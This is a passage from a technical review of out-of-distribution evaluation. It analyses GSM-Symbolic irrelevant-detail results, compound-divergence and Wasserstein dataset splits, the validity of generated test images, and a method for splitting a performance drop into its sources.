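The largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came when Mirzadeh and colleagues instead added a detail meant to be irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Ivanova and colleagues tested the drops and concluded that every model's was too large to be noise.

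*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 LessWrong post, repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions with irrelevant details were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable solver might take each detail into account, and passed only 117 of 945 as irrelevant. One rejected detail was that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers.

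On the unfiltered questions, the drop was about as large as in the original study. On the filtered questions, it was between zero and two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. This was true even of the GPT-4o version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* appeared, so progress since then can't be the whole explanation. A test with 117 questions could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30. The filter may also have kept the details that were easiest to ignore. Still, the result suggests that many of the models' "errors" were reasonable readings of unclear questions.

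The evidence from redrawn numbers supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. Some small models from 2023 and 2024 did worse on new versions of GSM8K questions, partly because the numbers were larger. For at least two of these models, memorised patterns are the best remaining explanation. Most of the individual drops are too uncertain to interpret, and none shows that language models in general can't reason. Długosz and colleagues tested no recent models and none with more than 30 billion parameters.

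## Dataset splits that maximise the distance between training and test data

The numbers in the redrawn arithmetic problems were larger as well as new. Splitting an existing dataset can avoid some side effects of this kind, because the researcher can maximise one chosen difference between the training and test data while keeping another small.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) tested whether a system can combine known parts in new ways. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Their test sets contain the same atoms as the training sets, in nearly the same proportions, but the compounds are as different as possible. They call this a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split.

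The main dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, that a program generated from 443 rules. A model has to translate each question into a formal database query, and only an exact match counts as correct. The program recorded every rule it used, so the rules can serve as atoms and the ways they connect as compounds.

One test question is "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for names. The training set has 1,432 "did" questions with two joined verbs and 909 with two joined objects, but none with both. All three models that Keysers and colleagues tested failed on this question in every run. The wrong query printed in their paper checks whether someone directed both M0 and M1 but edited only M0.

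### Computing the two divergences

Let p be the share of one atom or compound in the training set and q its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient adds up a product of these shares over all atoms or all compounds:

C = Σ p^α × q^(1−α)

The divergence is 1 − C. It is 0 if the two sets have identical shares and 1 if they have nothing in common.

For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats the training and test sets alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training than about how often it occurs there. A compound that makes up 1% of the training set and 50% of the test set adds 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.34 to C, compared with 0.50 if both shares were 50%. With α at 0.5, it would add only 0.07.

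Four questions from their paper are enough for a small example:

| | Question |
|---|---|
| A | Who directed Inception? |
| B | Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger? |
| C | Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger? |
| D | Who produced Inception? |

Suppose each question has three atoms: its opening ("Who" or "Did Christopher Nolan"), its verb and its film. Its compounds are the three pairs of those atoms. If A and B are the training set, each of the six atoms makes up a sixth of both sets:

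Atom divergence = 1 − 6 × (1/6)^0.5 × (1/6)^0.5 = 0

Each set has six compounds. The two sets share only "Who" with Inception and "Did Christopher Nolan" with Goldfinger:

Compound divergence = 1 − 2 × (1/6)^0.1 × (1/6)^0.9 = 0.67

There are only three ways to divide the four questions into pairs.

| Training set | Test set | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 0 | 0.67 |
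| A, D | B, C | 0.67 | 1 |
| A, C | B, D | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Training on A and D gives the highest compound divergence, but it leaves the name Goldfinger out of training, and a model might fail for that reason alone. Training on A and C causes the same problem by leaving out the verb "produce". The MCD method would choose the split in the first row.

The real calculation also includes larger compounds. To avoid counting one difference twice, it gives little weight to a compound that occurs mostly inside one particular larger compound.

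A large dataset has too many possible splits to try them all. Keysers and colleagues used a program that starts with two empty sets and adds examples one at a time, choosing each to keep both divergences close to their targets. It sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. They allowed an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and reached a compound divergence of about 0.70 on CFQ.

### Accuracy in 2019

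Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network from scratch on random splits and MCD splits of the same size. They also used SCAN, an older dataset in which a model turns commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into sequences of actions.

| Average accuracy | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
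| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

On splits between these extremes, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relationship for networks designed to combine known parts. MCD splits are also harder than most splits that withhold a single feature. In *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a method that adds recombined training examples scored 82% on two single-feature SCAN splits and less than 52% on the MCD splits.

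### What equal atoms rule out

Because the training and test sets have similar atoms, the drop in performance can't come from unknown words, rules missing in training, or a large change in how often each word or rule occurs. The randomly filled chess boards don't rule out such causes, though the shuffled boards in the memory experiments come closer because they kept the pieces of a real position.

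A looser condition on atoms weakens the guarantee. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to questions not generated by a program, and requires only that each atom appear at least once in training. A word could then appear once in training but in a hundred test questions, and a model might fail those questions because it had barely learned the word.

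Even the strict version does not control length. In the three MCD splits of CFQ, the correct queries are 19% to 37% longer on average in the test set than in the training set. Long questions contain more compounds, so the search can probably raise the divergence by putting more long questions in the test set.

Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake, but this effect alone is small. If the chance of an error at each step stayed the same, answers 37% longer would reduce an accuracy of 98% to 0.98^1.37, or about 97%. Accuracy can fall further when the test answers are longer than any in training. On a length-based split of SCAN, both transformers got nothing right.

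Keysers and colleagues compared length and compound divergence as explanations for the differences in accuracy across their CFQ splits. Length ratios accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation, and compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88%. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although it may still add to the difficulty.

Compound divergence also leaves much of the difference in scores unexplained. The three MCD splits of CFQ have almost the same divergence, between 0.69 and 0.71. But the models scored 29% to 37% on the first, so they must have averaged below 14% on the other two to produce the averages in the table. Length can't explain why those two were harder, because the first split has the largest difference in length. Some combinations must be harder to work out than others, but compound divergence counts them all in the same way.

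### More divergence, better scores

Accuracy can rise as training and test data diverge. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, kept a SCAN test set fixed and changed only the training data. The test required models to use "jump" in long commands after seeing it only on its own. Accuracy was at most about 3% with no added verbs. With 90 invented verbs that behave like "jump", it reached 93% in the best case, although the training set was only slightly larger.

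The invented verbs never occur in the test set, so adding them raises both divergences. If half of all compounds in training are missing from the test set and the others keep their relative shares, the compound divergence rises from 0 to 1 − 0.5^0.1 = 0.07. By this measure the training data are now further from the test data, even if the new material is exactly what a model needs to learn for the test.

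Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to use as a general measure of what a test requires. But their additions also raise atom divergence, and much faster than compound divergence. Atom divergence exceeds the 0.02 limit for an MCD split once 4% of the atoms in training are missing from the test set. Most of their training sets would therefore probably not qualify, and their result doesn't contradict a correlation found with the atoms held fixed.

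In one test, Moisio and colleagues gave a model sentences whose subject was a phrase such as "a cat on a mat", which had appeared only as an object in training. Accuracy rose from 1.7% to 69.3% as they added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, including ones with adjectives and relative clauses. Adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds had made no difference. The model had failed at first because its training data had too little variety, which counts against the idea that a low score reveals a fixed limit of the model.

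Divergence can still help predict performance when the training data stay the same. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) finds that divergence increases as the test moves away from the training setting and correlates with the models' performance.

### The same splits in 2026

Pretrained language models now do much better on CFQ. Fu and Liu (*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, 2026) fine-tuned two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Ordinary fine-tuning gave average accuracies of 81.1% and 78.7% on the three MCD splits, and adding reinforcement learning raised these to up to 83.9% and 80.8%. The first split was again the easiest, with scores around 90%.

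SCAN's length split remains hard for the same models, which got only 12% to 23% of its answers completely right. The scores are low partly because a single mistake makes an answer count as wrong. The best version of Llama matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions on average but produced 23% of the sequences without a mistake.

The improvement on CFQ is difficult to interpret because researchers no longer control all of the model's training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that a pretrained model may already have seen the combinations that a split withholds. Web text contains sentences about people who wrote and directed two films, for example. The rise from below 20% to about 80% could come from a better ability to combine known parts, from earlier exposure to the combinations, or from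 both.

Xu and colleagues suggest not splitting the data. They show a model all the examples, ask for a program that reproduces them, and measure how compactly the program captures the rule. This avoids the leak, but it measures whether a model can find and write down a rule, which is a different ability from applying one to a new case.

### Wasserstein splits

A split can also maximise a distance without holding anything else fixed. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. If three training sentences have 8, 10 and 12 words and three test sentences have 18, 20 and 28, pairing them in order of length gives the smallest average. The lengths move by 10, 10 and 16 words, so the distance is 12. The Chernoff divergence would be 1 for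 any two sets with no length in common, whether the lengths differed by one word or fifty.

Finding the split that maximises the distance between training and test data would take too long, so Søgaard and colleagues approximated it. They picked a sentence at random, made its nearest neighbours the test set and trained on the rest. The test set is then a cluster of similar sentences, which may share a topic, a style, a typical length or a set of rare words. Any of these could make the test harder or easier.

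They also made splits that put the longest sentences in the test set, and collected new data from similar sources. The table shows five of their seven tasks. Each figure is the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoids, so a negative figure means the model did worse than guessing.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Wasserstein split | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 96.2% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
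| Identifying a word in a sentence | 52.7% | 23.2% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Detecting swapped words | 80.8% | 69.5% | 70.6% | 45.0% |
| Predicting emojis | 12.5% | 19.6% | −4.0% | 9.1% |
| Classifying news | 68.1% | 72.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |

In the word-identification task, testing on long sentences lowered the score as much as the Wasserstein split did. If the Wasserstein test sets also had unusual lengths, length alone could account for the drop. In the emoji and news tasks, long sentences were easier than random ones, perhaps because they contain more clues. An uncontrolled difference in length could therefore make the effect of distance look too small in one task and too large in another.

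This matters less for Søgaard and colleagues' purpose of predicting how well a model does on new data. The Wasserstein splits gave the most accurate predictions on average, with a mean squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.030 for random splits. In four of the seven tasks, the new data were even harder than the Wasserstein test sets.

In word segmentation, *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) maximises the distance between the training and test distributions of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. This is almost the reverse of an MCD split, because morphemes are the atoms in this task, and Keysers and colleagues keep the atom distributions similar. A model could fail such a test simply because it has never seen some of the morphemes. According to an earlier study of the same task, *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic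 Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (2022), results from these splits and from random ones are arguably not directly comparable.

### Searching for the split that fails

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, searched for test regions on which a model does badly, whereas the searches described so far do not use a model's errors. Their data were tables of numbers, such as measurements of concrete and its strength, and the model predicted one column from the others.

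Their program selects a region of the data, uses the rows in it as the test set and trains a simple model on the rest. An evolutionary algorithm then varies the region to make the model's predictions worse. The program saves a split each time the model's score reaches a new low, and the researchers kept only the splits in the lowest third of the score range for each dataset.

The score is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

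A drop found in this way overstates the typical effect of distance. Suppose 100 regions are equally far from the training data and reduce R² by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 because some regions are harder than others. If the reductions are normally distributed, the largest of the 100 will typically be about 0.45. Even if distance had no effect and the average reduction were zero, a search for the worst region would still typically find a drop of about 0.25.

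The search could also lower R² without making the predictions worse. If a model's squared error averages 4 everywhere and outcomes have a variance of 100 across the dataset, R² is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. In a region where outcomes have a variance of only 2, the same errors give 1 − 4/2 = −1. A search for low R² will therefore favour regions where the outcome hardly varies, whether or not they are far from the training data.

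Dimitriadis and colleagues treated a fall in R² as the sign that a test set was out-of-distribution. They had no separate measure of distance, and they acknowledge that a more direct measure would be better. Because they used the fall in R² to define distance, their experiment can't show how much distance contributes to that fall.

The splits can still be used to compare models, which was the researchers' aim. They tested a model that adds up smooth curves against LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. On the treasury dataset, LightGBM's R² fell from 0.99 to −0.28, while the smooth model's fell from 0.995 to 0.90. Across 22 datasets, the smooth model's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average.

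That average depends on which datasets are included. The researchers excluded 18 of the original 40, including those on which both models had a negative R². On one of these, cpu-small, R² was −232 for the smooth model and −5.5 for LightGBM. Including this dataset alone would have reversed the result, although it is reasonable to leave out a test that both models fail.

The comparison also depends on the simple model used in the search. For 16 of the 22 datasets, this was a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the average of the most similar training rows. Decision trees also average nearby data, so they may well do badly in the same regions, where a smooth model can still predict well. The smooth model's advantage averaged 0.31 on those 16 datasets and 0.07 on the other six. Two extreme results cause most of that difference, so it is only weak evidence of bias.

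Searching for failures can prove that a model has weak regions, which is useful to know before anyone relies on the model. To estimate how much performance typically drops with distance from the training data, researchers would have to choose test regions by a measured distance, without looking at any model's errors, and average the results.

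## Generated images that may no longer have a right answer

When researchers split an existing dataset, every test input keeps its original answer, whereas a newly generated image comes without one. A program can list the legal moves on any valid chess board, but no rule decides whether a distorted picture still shows a 5. An image classifier can't settle this either, because it assigns one of a fixed set of classes to every picture. A classifier of animals will name an animal even for a picture of a car. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore defines a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign one of the classes. If nobody can, the image has no right answer, and the classifier's output can't be counted as an error.

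### From static to plausible images

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256^784 forms, or about 10^1888. If a program picks every pixel at random, the result is practically always static. Static is certainly out-of-distribution, but recognising it proves little because average brightness is enough to tell it from a handwritten digit. The average brightness of 784 random pixels nearly always lies between 120 and 135 on a scale from 0 to 255, while a digit on a black background is much darker. A detector that measured only brightness could still miss every unfamiliar image that looks like a digit.

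Random outliers can also be too close to normal data, especially in a space with few dimensions. Krumbiegel and colleagues reduce the influence of such points when they train a detector, by giving each synthetic outlier a weight:

weight = 1 − f_normal / max(f_normal, f_outlier)

The two f values are the densities of normal data and synthetic outliers at that point. The weight is 0.75 where normal data are a quarter as dense as the outliers, and zero where they are at least as dense. On aerosol data, a detector trained with weighted outliers gave better-calibrated confidence scores than one trained without outliers, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

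Most test generators avoid producing static by starting from an image whose class is known. DeepXplore adds patches to it or changes the lighting, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Both choose the changes most likely to mislead the classifier and assume that the class stays the same. Their images remain close to the originals, so the two methods leave most of the space of possible images untested.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, search further away with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into an image. After training on digits, the decoder turns most vectors into something like a digit, so changing the vector during the search mostly produces plausible pictures. The same approach can use generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network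 can't distinguish from real ones, or diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step.

### Surprise adequacy

A search can also reward images for being unusual to the classifier itself. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure this from the classifier's internal activations. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) compares the activations a(x) for a new image with those for n training images:

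f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two sets of activations are close together. LSA is therefore high when few training images have similar activations.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances between activations:

DSA(x) = d₁ / d₂

Here d₁ is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image that the classifier puts in the same class, and d₂ is the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other class. If d₂ is 5, an image with a d₁ of 2 has a surprise of 0.4, and one with a d₁ of 6 has a surprise of 1.2.

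Kim and colleagues recommend test sets that cover a range of surprise values up to a limit. Beyond that limit, an image may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign given to a classifier of animals. Kang and colleagues illustrated the problem by searching for images with a chosen LSA value, changing one number at a time and keeping each change that brought the value closer to the target. Searching over pixels produced static, while searching over latent vectors produced an image with the same score that looked like a digit. They show only one such pair, but it is enough to prove that you can't tell from a surprise value whether an image means anything.

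### One search from start to finish

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. It tries to minimise a fitness score:

fitness = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

If the expected class is 5 and the classifier gives 5 a confidence of 0.90 and 3 a confidence of 0.07, the fitness is 0.83. A negative score means that the classifier has changed its answer. The search works as follows:

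1. Turn a starting vector into an image. If the classifier already gets it wrong, stop.
2. Make 25 variants of the vector. Each is the old vector plus δ × noise, where δ is the step size and the noise is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution for every number in the vector.
3. Turn the variants into images and compute their fitness. If the lowest score is negative, report that image as an error and stop.
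4. Keep the ten vectors with the lowest scores. Double δ if the best score is the same as in the previous round, and otherwise reset it to its initial value.
5. Make 15 new vectors. For each, pick two of the ten at random, join the first part of one to the last part of the other, add noise as in step 2, and cut off any values outside the range seen when the generative model was trained.
6. Return to step 3 with these 25 vectors, for up to 250 rounds.

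Suppose the classifier gives the best image after some rounds 0.48 for 5 and 0.46 for 3, and gives the next one 0.44 and 0.49. The fitness falls from 0.02 to −0.05, and the search reports an error. The image might still be a badly written 5, or it might have become a 3, in which case the classifier is right. The fitness score is the same either way because it doesn't depend on what a person would see. Kang and colleagues print an image from a similar search that could be a 4 or a 9, so neither answer is clearly an error.

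### Correct answers counted as errors

Even if only a small share of the generated images have changed class, they can produce most of the apparent errors. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images from pictures of a 5, and 100 of them have turned into other digits. If the classifier names 98% of images correctly, it will name the new digit in 98 of those 100, and all 98 answers will be counted as errors because the images are still labeled 5. It will make only 18 real errors on the 900 images that still show a 5. The share of false errors grows as the classifier gets more accurate.

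Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens. They ran five generators on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, until each had produced 100 images that the classifier no longer recognised as a 5. They also ran four of the generators on pictures of pizza from the larger ImageNet dataset and collected 20 images from each. Two of 220 paid raters looked at each image and either chose a class or marked it invalid. The researchers discarded images if the two raters disagreed about validity.

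| Generator | What it changes | MNIST, valid | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, valid | SVHN, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Patches and lighting | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Faint pixel noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a GAN | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

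The "label kept" columns give shares of the valid images. SINVAD's images look convincing, but many show a different digit. On SVHN, its 100 apparent errors included 67 images the raters accepted as house numbers, and only about six of those still showed a 5.

Some of the lost labels on SVHN may be due to the original photographs rather than the generators. DLFuzz changes an image so slightly that it should rarely turn a 5 into another digit, yet half of its valid images lost their label. Some of the originals were probably hard to read, since the photographs are small and often include neighbouring digits. Ratings of the unaltered photographs would show how much of the loss they account for.

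### Do larger steps lose more labels?

Maryam and colleagues tested two initial step sizes, one ten times the other, with 364 raters. The table gives the results for their diffusion model, which started from 100 seeds per task. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Task | Small steps: apparent errors | Valid | Label kept | Large steps: apparent errors | Valid | Label kept |
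|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44 | 20 | 6 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | 66 | 26 | 15 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78 | 47 | 29 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 86 | 79 | 39 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 71 | 70 | 65 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

On SVHN, larger steps produced more apparent errors but far fewer confirmed ones. Across all three kinds of model and all five tasks, the raters confirmed 271 of 715 apparent errors (38%) with small steps and 363 of 1,104 (33%) with large steps. Images on which the raters disagreed were counted as unconfirmed, so the true shares may be higher.

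The confirmed share fell with larger steps in eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, rose in five and stayed the same in two. This is only weak support for the idea that images lose their correct label as they move further from the starting point. But step size is a poor measure of distance. A search with small steps runs for more rounds and doubles its step whenever it gets stuck, so it may end up just as far away. A better test would measure the final distance and ask raters about all the generated images, including those the classifier got right.

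### Automatic checks that measure familiarity

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate them. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained a VAE on the classifier's own training data and calculated how likely the VAE was to reproduce each generated image. They called an image invalid if this probability was below a threshold chosen to separate digits from pictures of clothes or, for SVHN, from CIFAR-10 photographs. They applied the check to images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic, on eight networks. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid, including every image from DeepConcolic.

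That figure does not mean that 42% of the images had no right answer, because this kind of check can also reject images that people can read. Riccio and Tonella compared the same kind of check with their raters' judgements. Of the DeepXplore digits on which the raters agreed, the check rejected 65 of the 75 that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not. It also rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits, all of which were readable. Many of these images had a background that was not completely black, which never happens in MNIST but doesn't bother a human reader. Across all generators and datasets, the study's two automatic checks matched the raters' judgements 78% of the time.

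A check of this kind measures how familiar an image is. If researchers use it to filter an out-of-distribution test, it will remove readable but unfamiliar images, which are the ones they need. It can also accept meaningless images. Both checks accepted every ImageNet image from SINVAD, but of the images the raters agreed on, they judged only 60% valid.

Dola and colleagues also built their check into the generator. At each step, their program changes the image to increase this sum:

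objective = original objective + λ × probability under the VAE

The original objective rewards errors and the activation of more neurons, and λ sets the weight given to familiarity. Adding the familiarity term to DeepXplore produced 5.6 times as many valid images for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. But the same VAE guided the search and determined which images counted as valid, so these gains don't show that people would find more of the images readable.

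### Keeping the answer while moving away

Newer methods control the change more closely. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the vector is unchanged, and with ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. On MNIST, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of images that people accepted from 44% to 80%. Each share comes from only 25 images, and at ψ = 0.5 the share fell to 68%. The accepted images also became more alike, with the average perceptual difference between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152. The method produces more valid images by making them more typical, which limits its use for tests on unfamiliar images.

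Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, explicitly require both distance and meaning. They argue that a point with few training examples nearby may be a useful rare case, but may also have drifted into another class or into images that mean nothing. Their program adds random noise to the latent vectors of unusual training examples and keeps a candidate v only if it passes two tests:

E(v) ≥ τ₁ and cos(v, t) ≥ τ₂

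E is high when the training data give little support to v, and the cosine measures how closely v points along t, the direction that represents the intended class. The program chooses the passing candidate with the highest E. This states the goal sensibly, but the second test relies on a learned representation, which may be unreliable far from the training data. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also limits the search, by pairing each starting image with reference images from other classes and making one controlled change per pair. According to the paper, inconsistencies may still arise where the classifier's prediction is ambiguous.

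Another approach is to change something that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) alter one feature of a generated image at a time. If the task is to detect glasses, changing the eyebrows should make no difference, so a large change in the classifier's output reveals a fault. They use a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, to label each altered feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. This gives a clearer reason for each failure, but it depends on the labels being correct, and the features can't be separated perfectly, so changing the glasses may also change the eyebrows slightly.

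### Does seeking distance find more real failures?

The safest evidence comes from existing images whose labels are known. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) ranked test images by surprise and measured how early the misclassified ones appeared. Higher scores mean that misclassified images come earlier, and a random order scores about 50%. The mixed sets combine ordinary images with corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images, and each score is based on 100 separately trained networks.

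| Images ranked by | MNIST | MNIST, mixed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.5% | 65.1% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 57.9% |
| Classifier's own uncertainty | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Distance-based surprise finds real errors faster than chance, but likelihood-based surprise does not help on CIFAR-10. Both are worse than ranking by uncertainty, which starts with the images on which the classifier's highest confidence is lowest. They are also much slower. Ranking a set of MNIST images took about 18 minutes with distance-based surprise and one second with uncertainty. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, had already cut the computing time by up to 97%.

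The best comparison for generated images is a test on Martian landscapes in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025). The network under test labels every pixel as soil, sand, rock or bedrock. A simulator produces a map of the terrain and a GAN turns it into a realistic picture, so the correct labels are known as long as the picture matches the map. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas, from 0 to 1, and a lower score means a worse failure.

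Randomly chosen scenes had an average overlap of 0.62, compared with 0.51 for scenes found by a surprise-guided search. The search therefore found worse failures, but surprise may not explain the whole drop, because the search also rewarded images for differing from each other. Another version with the same reward for variety, but guided by the network's uncertainty instead of surprise, lowered the overlap only to 0.60, which suggests that variety alone explains little of the drop. The printed formulas leave some doubt about both versions. The search minimises its scores, so the formulas as printed would make it prefer unsurprising images and confident predictions. The text describes the opposite aim, so the formulas probably omit an inversion.

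Random sampling also produced much less varied scenes, as it did in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024). But the surprising scenes were not especially hard compared with real photographs, on which the network's average overlap was 0.49. The most effective search, with an overlap of 0.46, targeted scenes in which the network labelled an image and its mirror image inconsistently, and didn't use distance from the training data.

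## How to tell unfamiliarity from difficulty

Every kind of generated test changes something besides familiarity. Researchers have accounted for these other changes in different ways, and the share of the performance drop that remained ranged from almost none to most of it.

| Test | Meant to change | Also changed | Check | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly filled boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning | Distance from known positions | Checks, material, number of legal moves | Same share of checks in both sets | 1.6 of 12.2 points |
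| 20 random opening moves, Karvonen's larger model | Familiarity of the position | Apparent skill of the players | Adding the skill vector | About half |
| Surplus pieces, chess-only model | Kinds of piece on the board | Number of good moves, stage of the game | Puzzles with one good move | 3 points instead of 26 |
| Shuffled boards, human recall | Familiar patterns | Relations between pieces | Mirrored boards | A loss of about a fifth instead of most |
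| Shuffled alphabets, GPT-4 | Order of the letters | Amount of searching and counting | Code and written reasoning | No significant gap to people |
| Redrawn numbers, 20 open models | Memorised answers | Size of the numbers | Adjusting for size | 4 of 8 significant changes |
| Dataset splits with equal atoms | Combinations of known parts | Length of the answers | Length as a rival explanation | Most of it |
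| Generated pictures | Distance from ordinary pictures | The correct answer | Human raters | 33% to 38% of apparent errors |

The last column mixes points, shares and counts of models, so its rows can't be averaged into a typical figure. Each control removes only one rival explanation, so what remains in a row can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. A control can also remove too much. If GPT-5 handles checks badly because the boards around them are strange, giving both sets the same share of checks subtracts part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

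The results are easiest to interpret when researchers build the control into the inputs, as with mirrored boards and equal atoms. An adjustment made afterwards depends on how many inputs of each kind were randomly generated. For example, only 17 of the positions reached by random moves had a king in check.

### Splitting a drop into three parts

A performance drop is the difference between average performance on familiar inputs and on new ones. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop among three sources: harder but familiar kinds of input, a changed relation between input and answer, and inputs that are rare or missing in the familiar data.

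Suppose the inputs fall into kinds. A kind makes up a share f of the familiar set and t of the test set, and the system's error rates on it are F and T. Nobody can compare F with T for a kind that occurs in only one of the sets. Cai and colleagues therefore compare them on a shared distribution, which favours kinds that are common in both. Its shares s are proportional to

f × t / (f + t)

The drop is then the sum of three terms:

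Harder familiar kinds: Σ (s − f) × F

Changed relation: Σ s × (T − F)

Rare or unseen kinds: Σ (t − s) × T

The table gives an invented example, in which the errors are illegal moves.

| | Share of familiar set | Share of test set | Share of shared distribution | Errors, familiar set | Errors, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| Single check | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 24% |
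| Double check | 0% | 50% | 0% | unknown | 60% |

The formula gives 0.1875 for positions without check and 0.125 for those with a single check, a ratio of 60 to 40. Four averages follow:

Familiar set: 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%

Shared distribution, familiar error rates: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%

Shared distribution, test error rates: 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 24% = 14.4%

Test set: 0.25 × 8% + 0.25 × 24% + 0.5 × 60% = 38%

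Of the 30-point rise in errors, 2.4 points come from harder familiar kinds, 4 from the changed relation and 23.6 from rare or unseen kinds. These figures depend partly on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues mention an alternative that uses the smaller of f and t. Here it would give each of the two familiar kinds a 50% share and change the three parts to 4, 4 and 22 points.

Real inputs seldom fall neatly into three kinds, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess which set an input came from. When the sets are the same size, each familiar input is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from the test set, and each test input by the estimated probability that it came from the familiar set. Inputs that the classifier can't place confidently count most in both sets.

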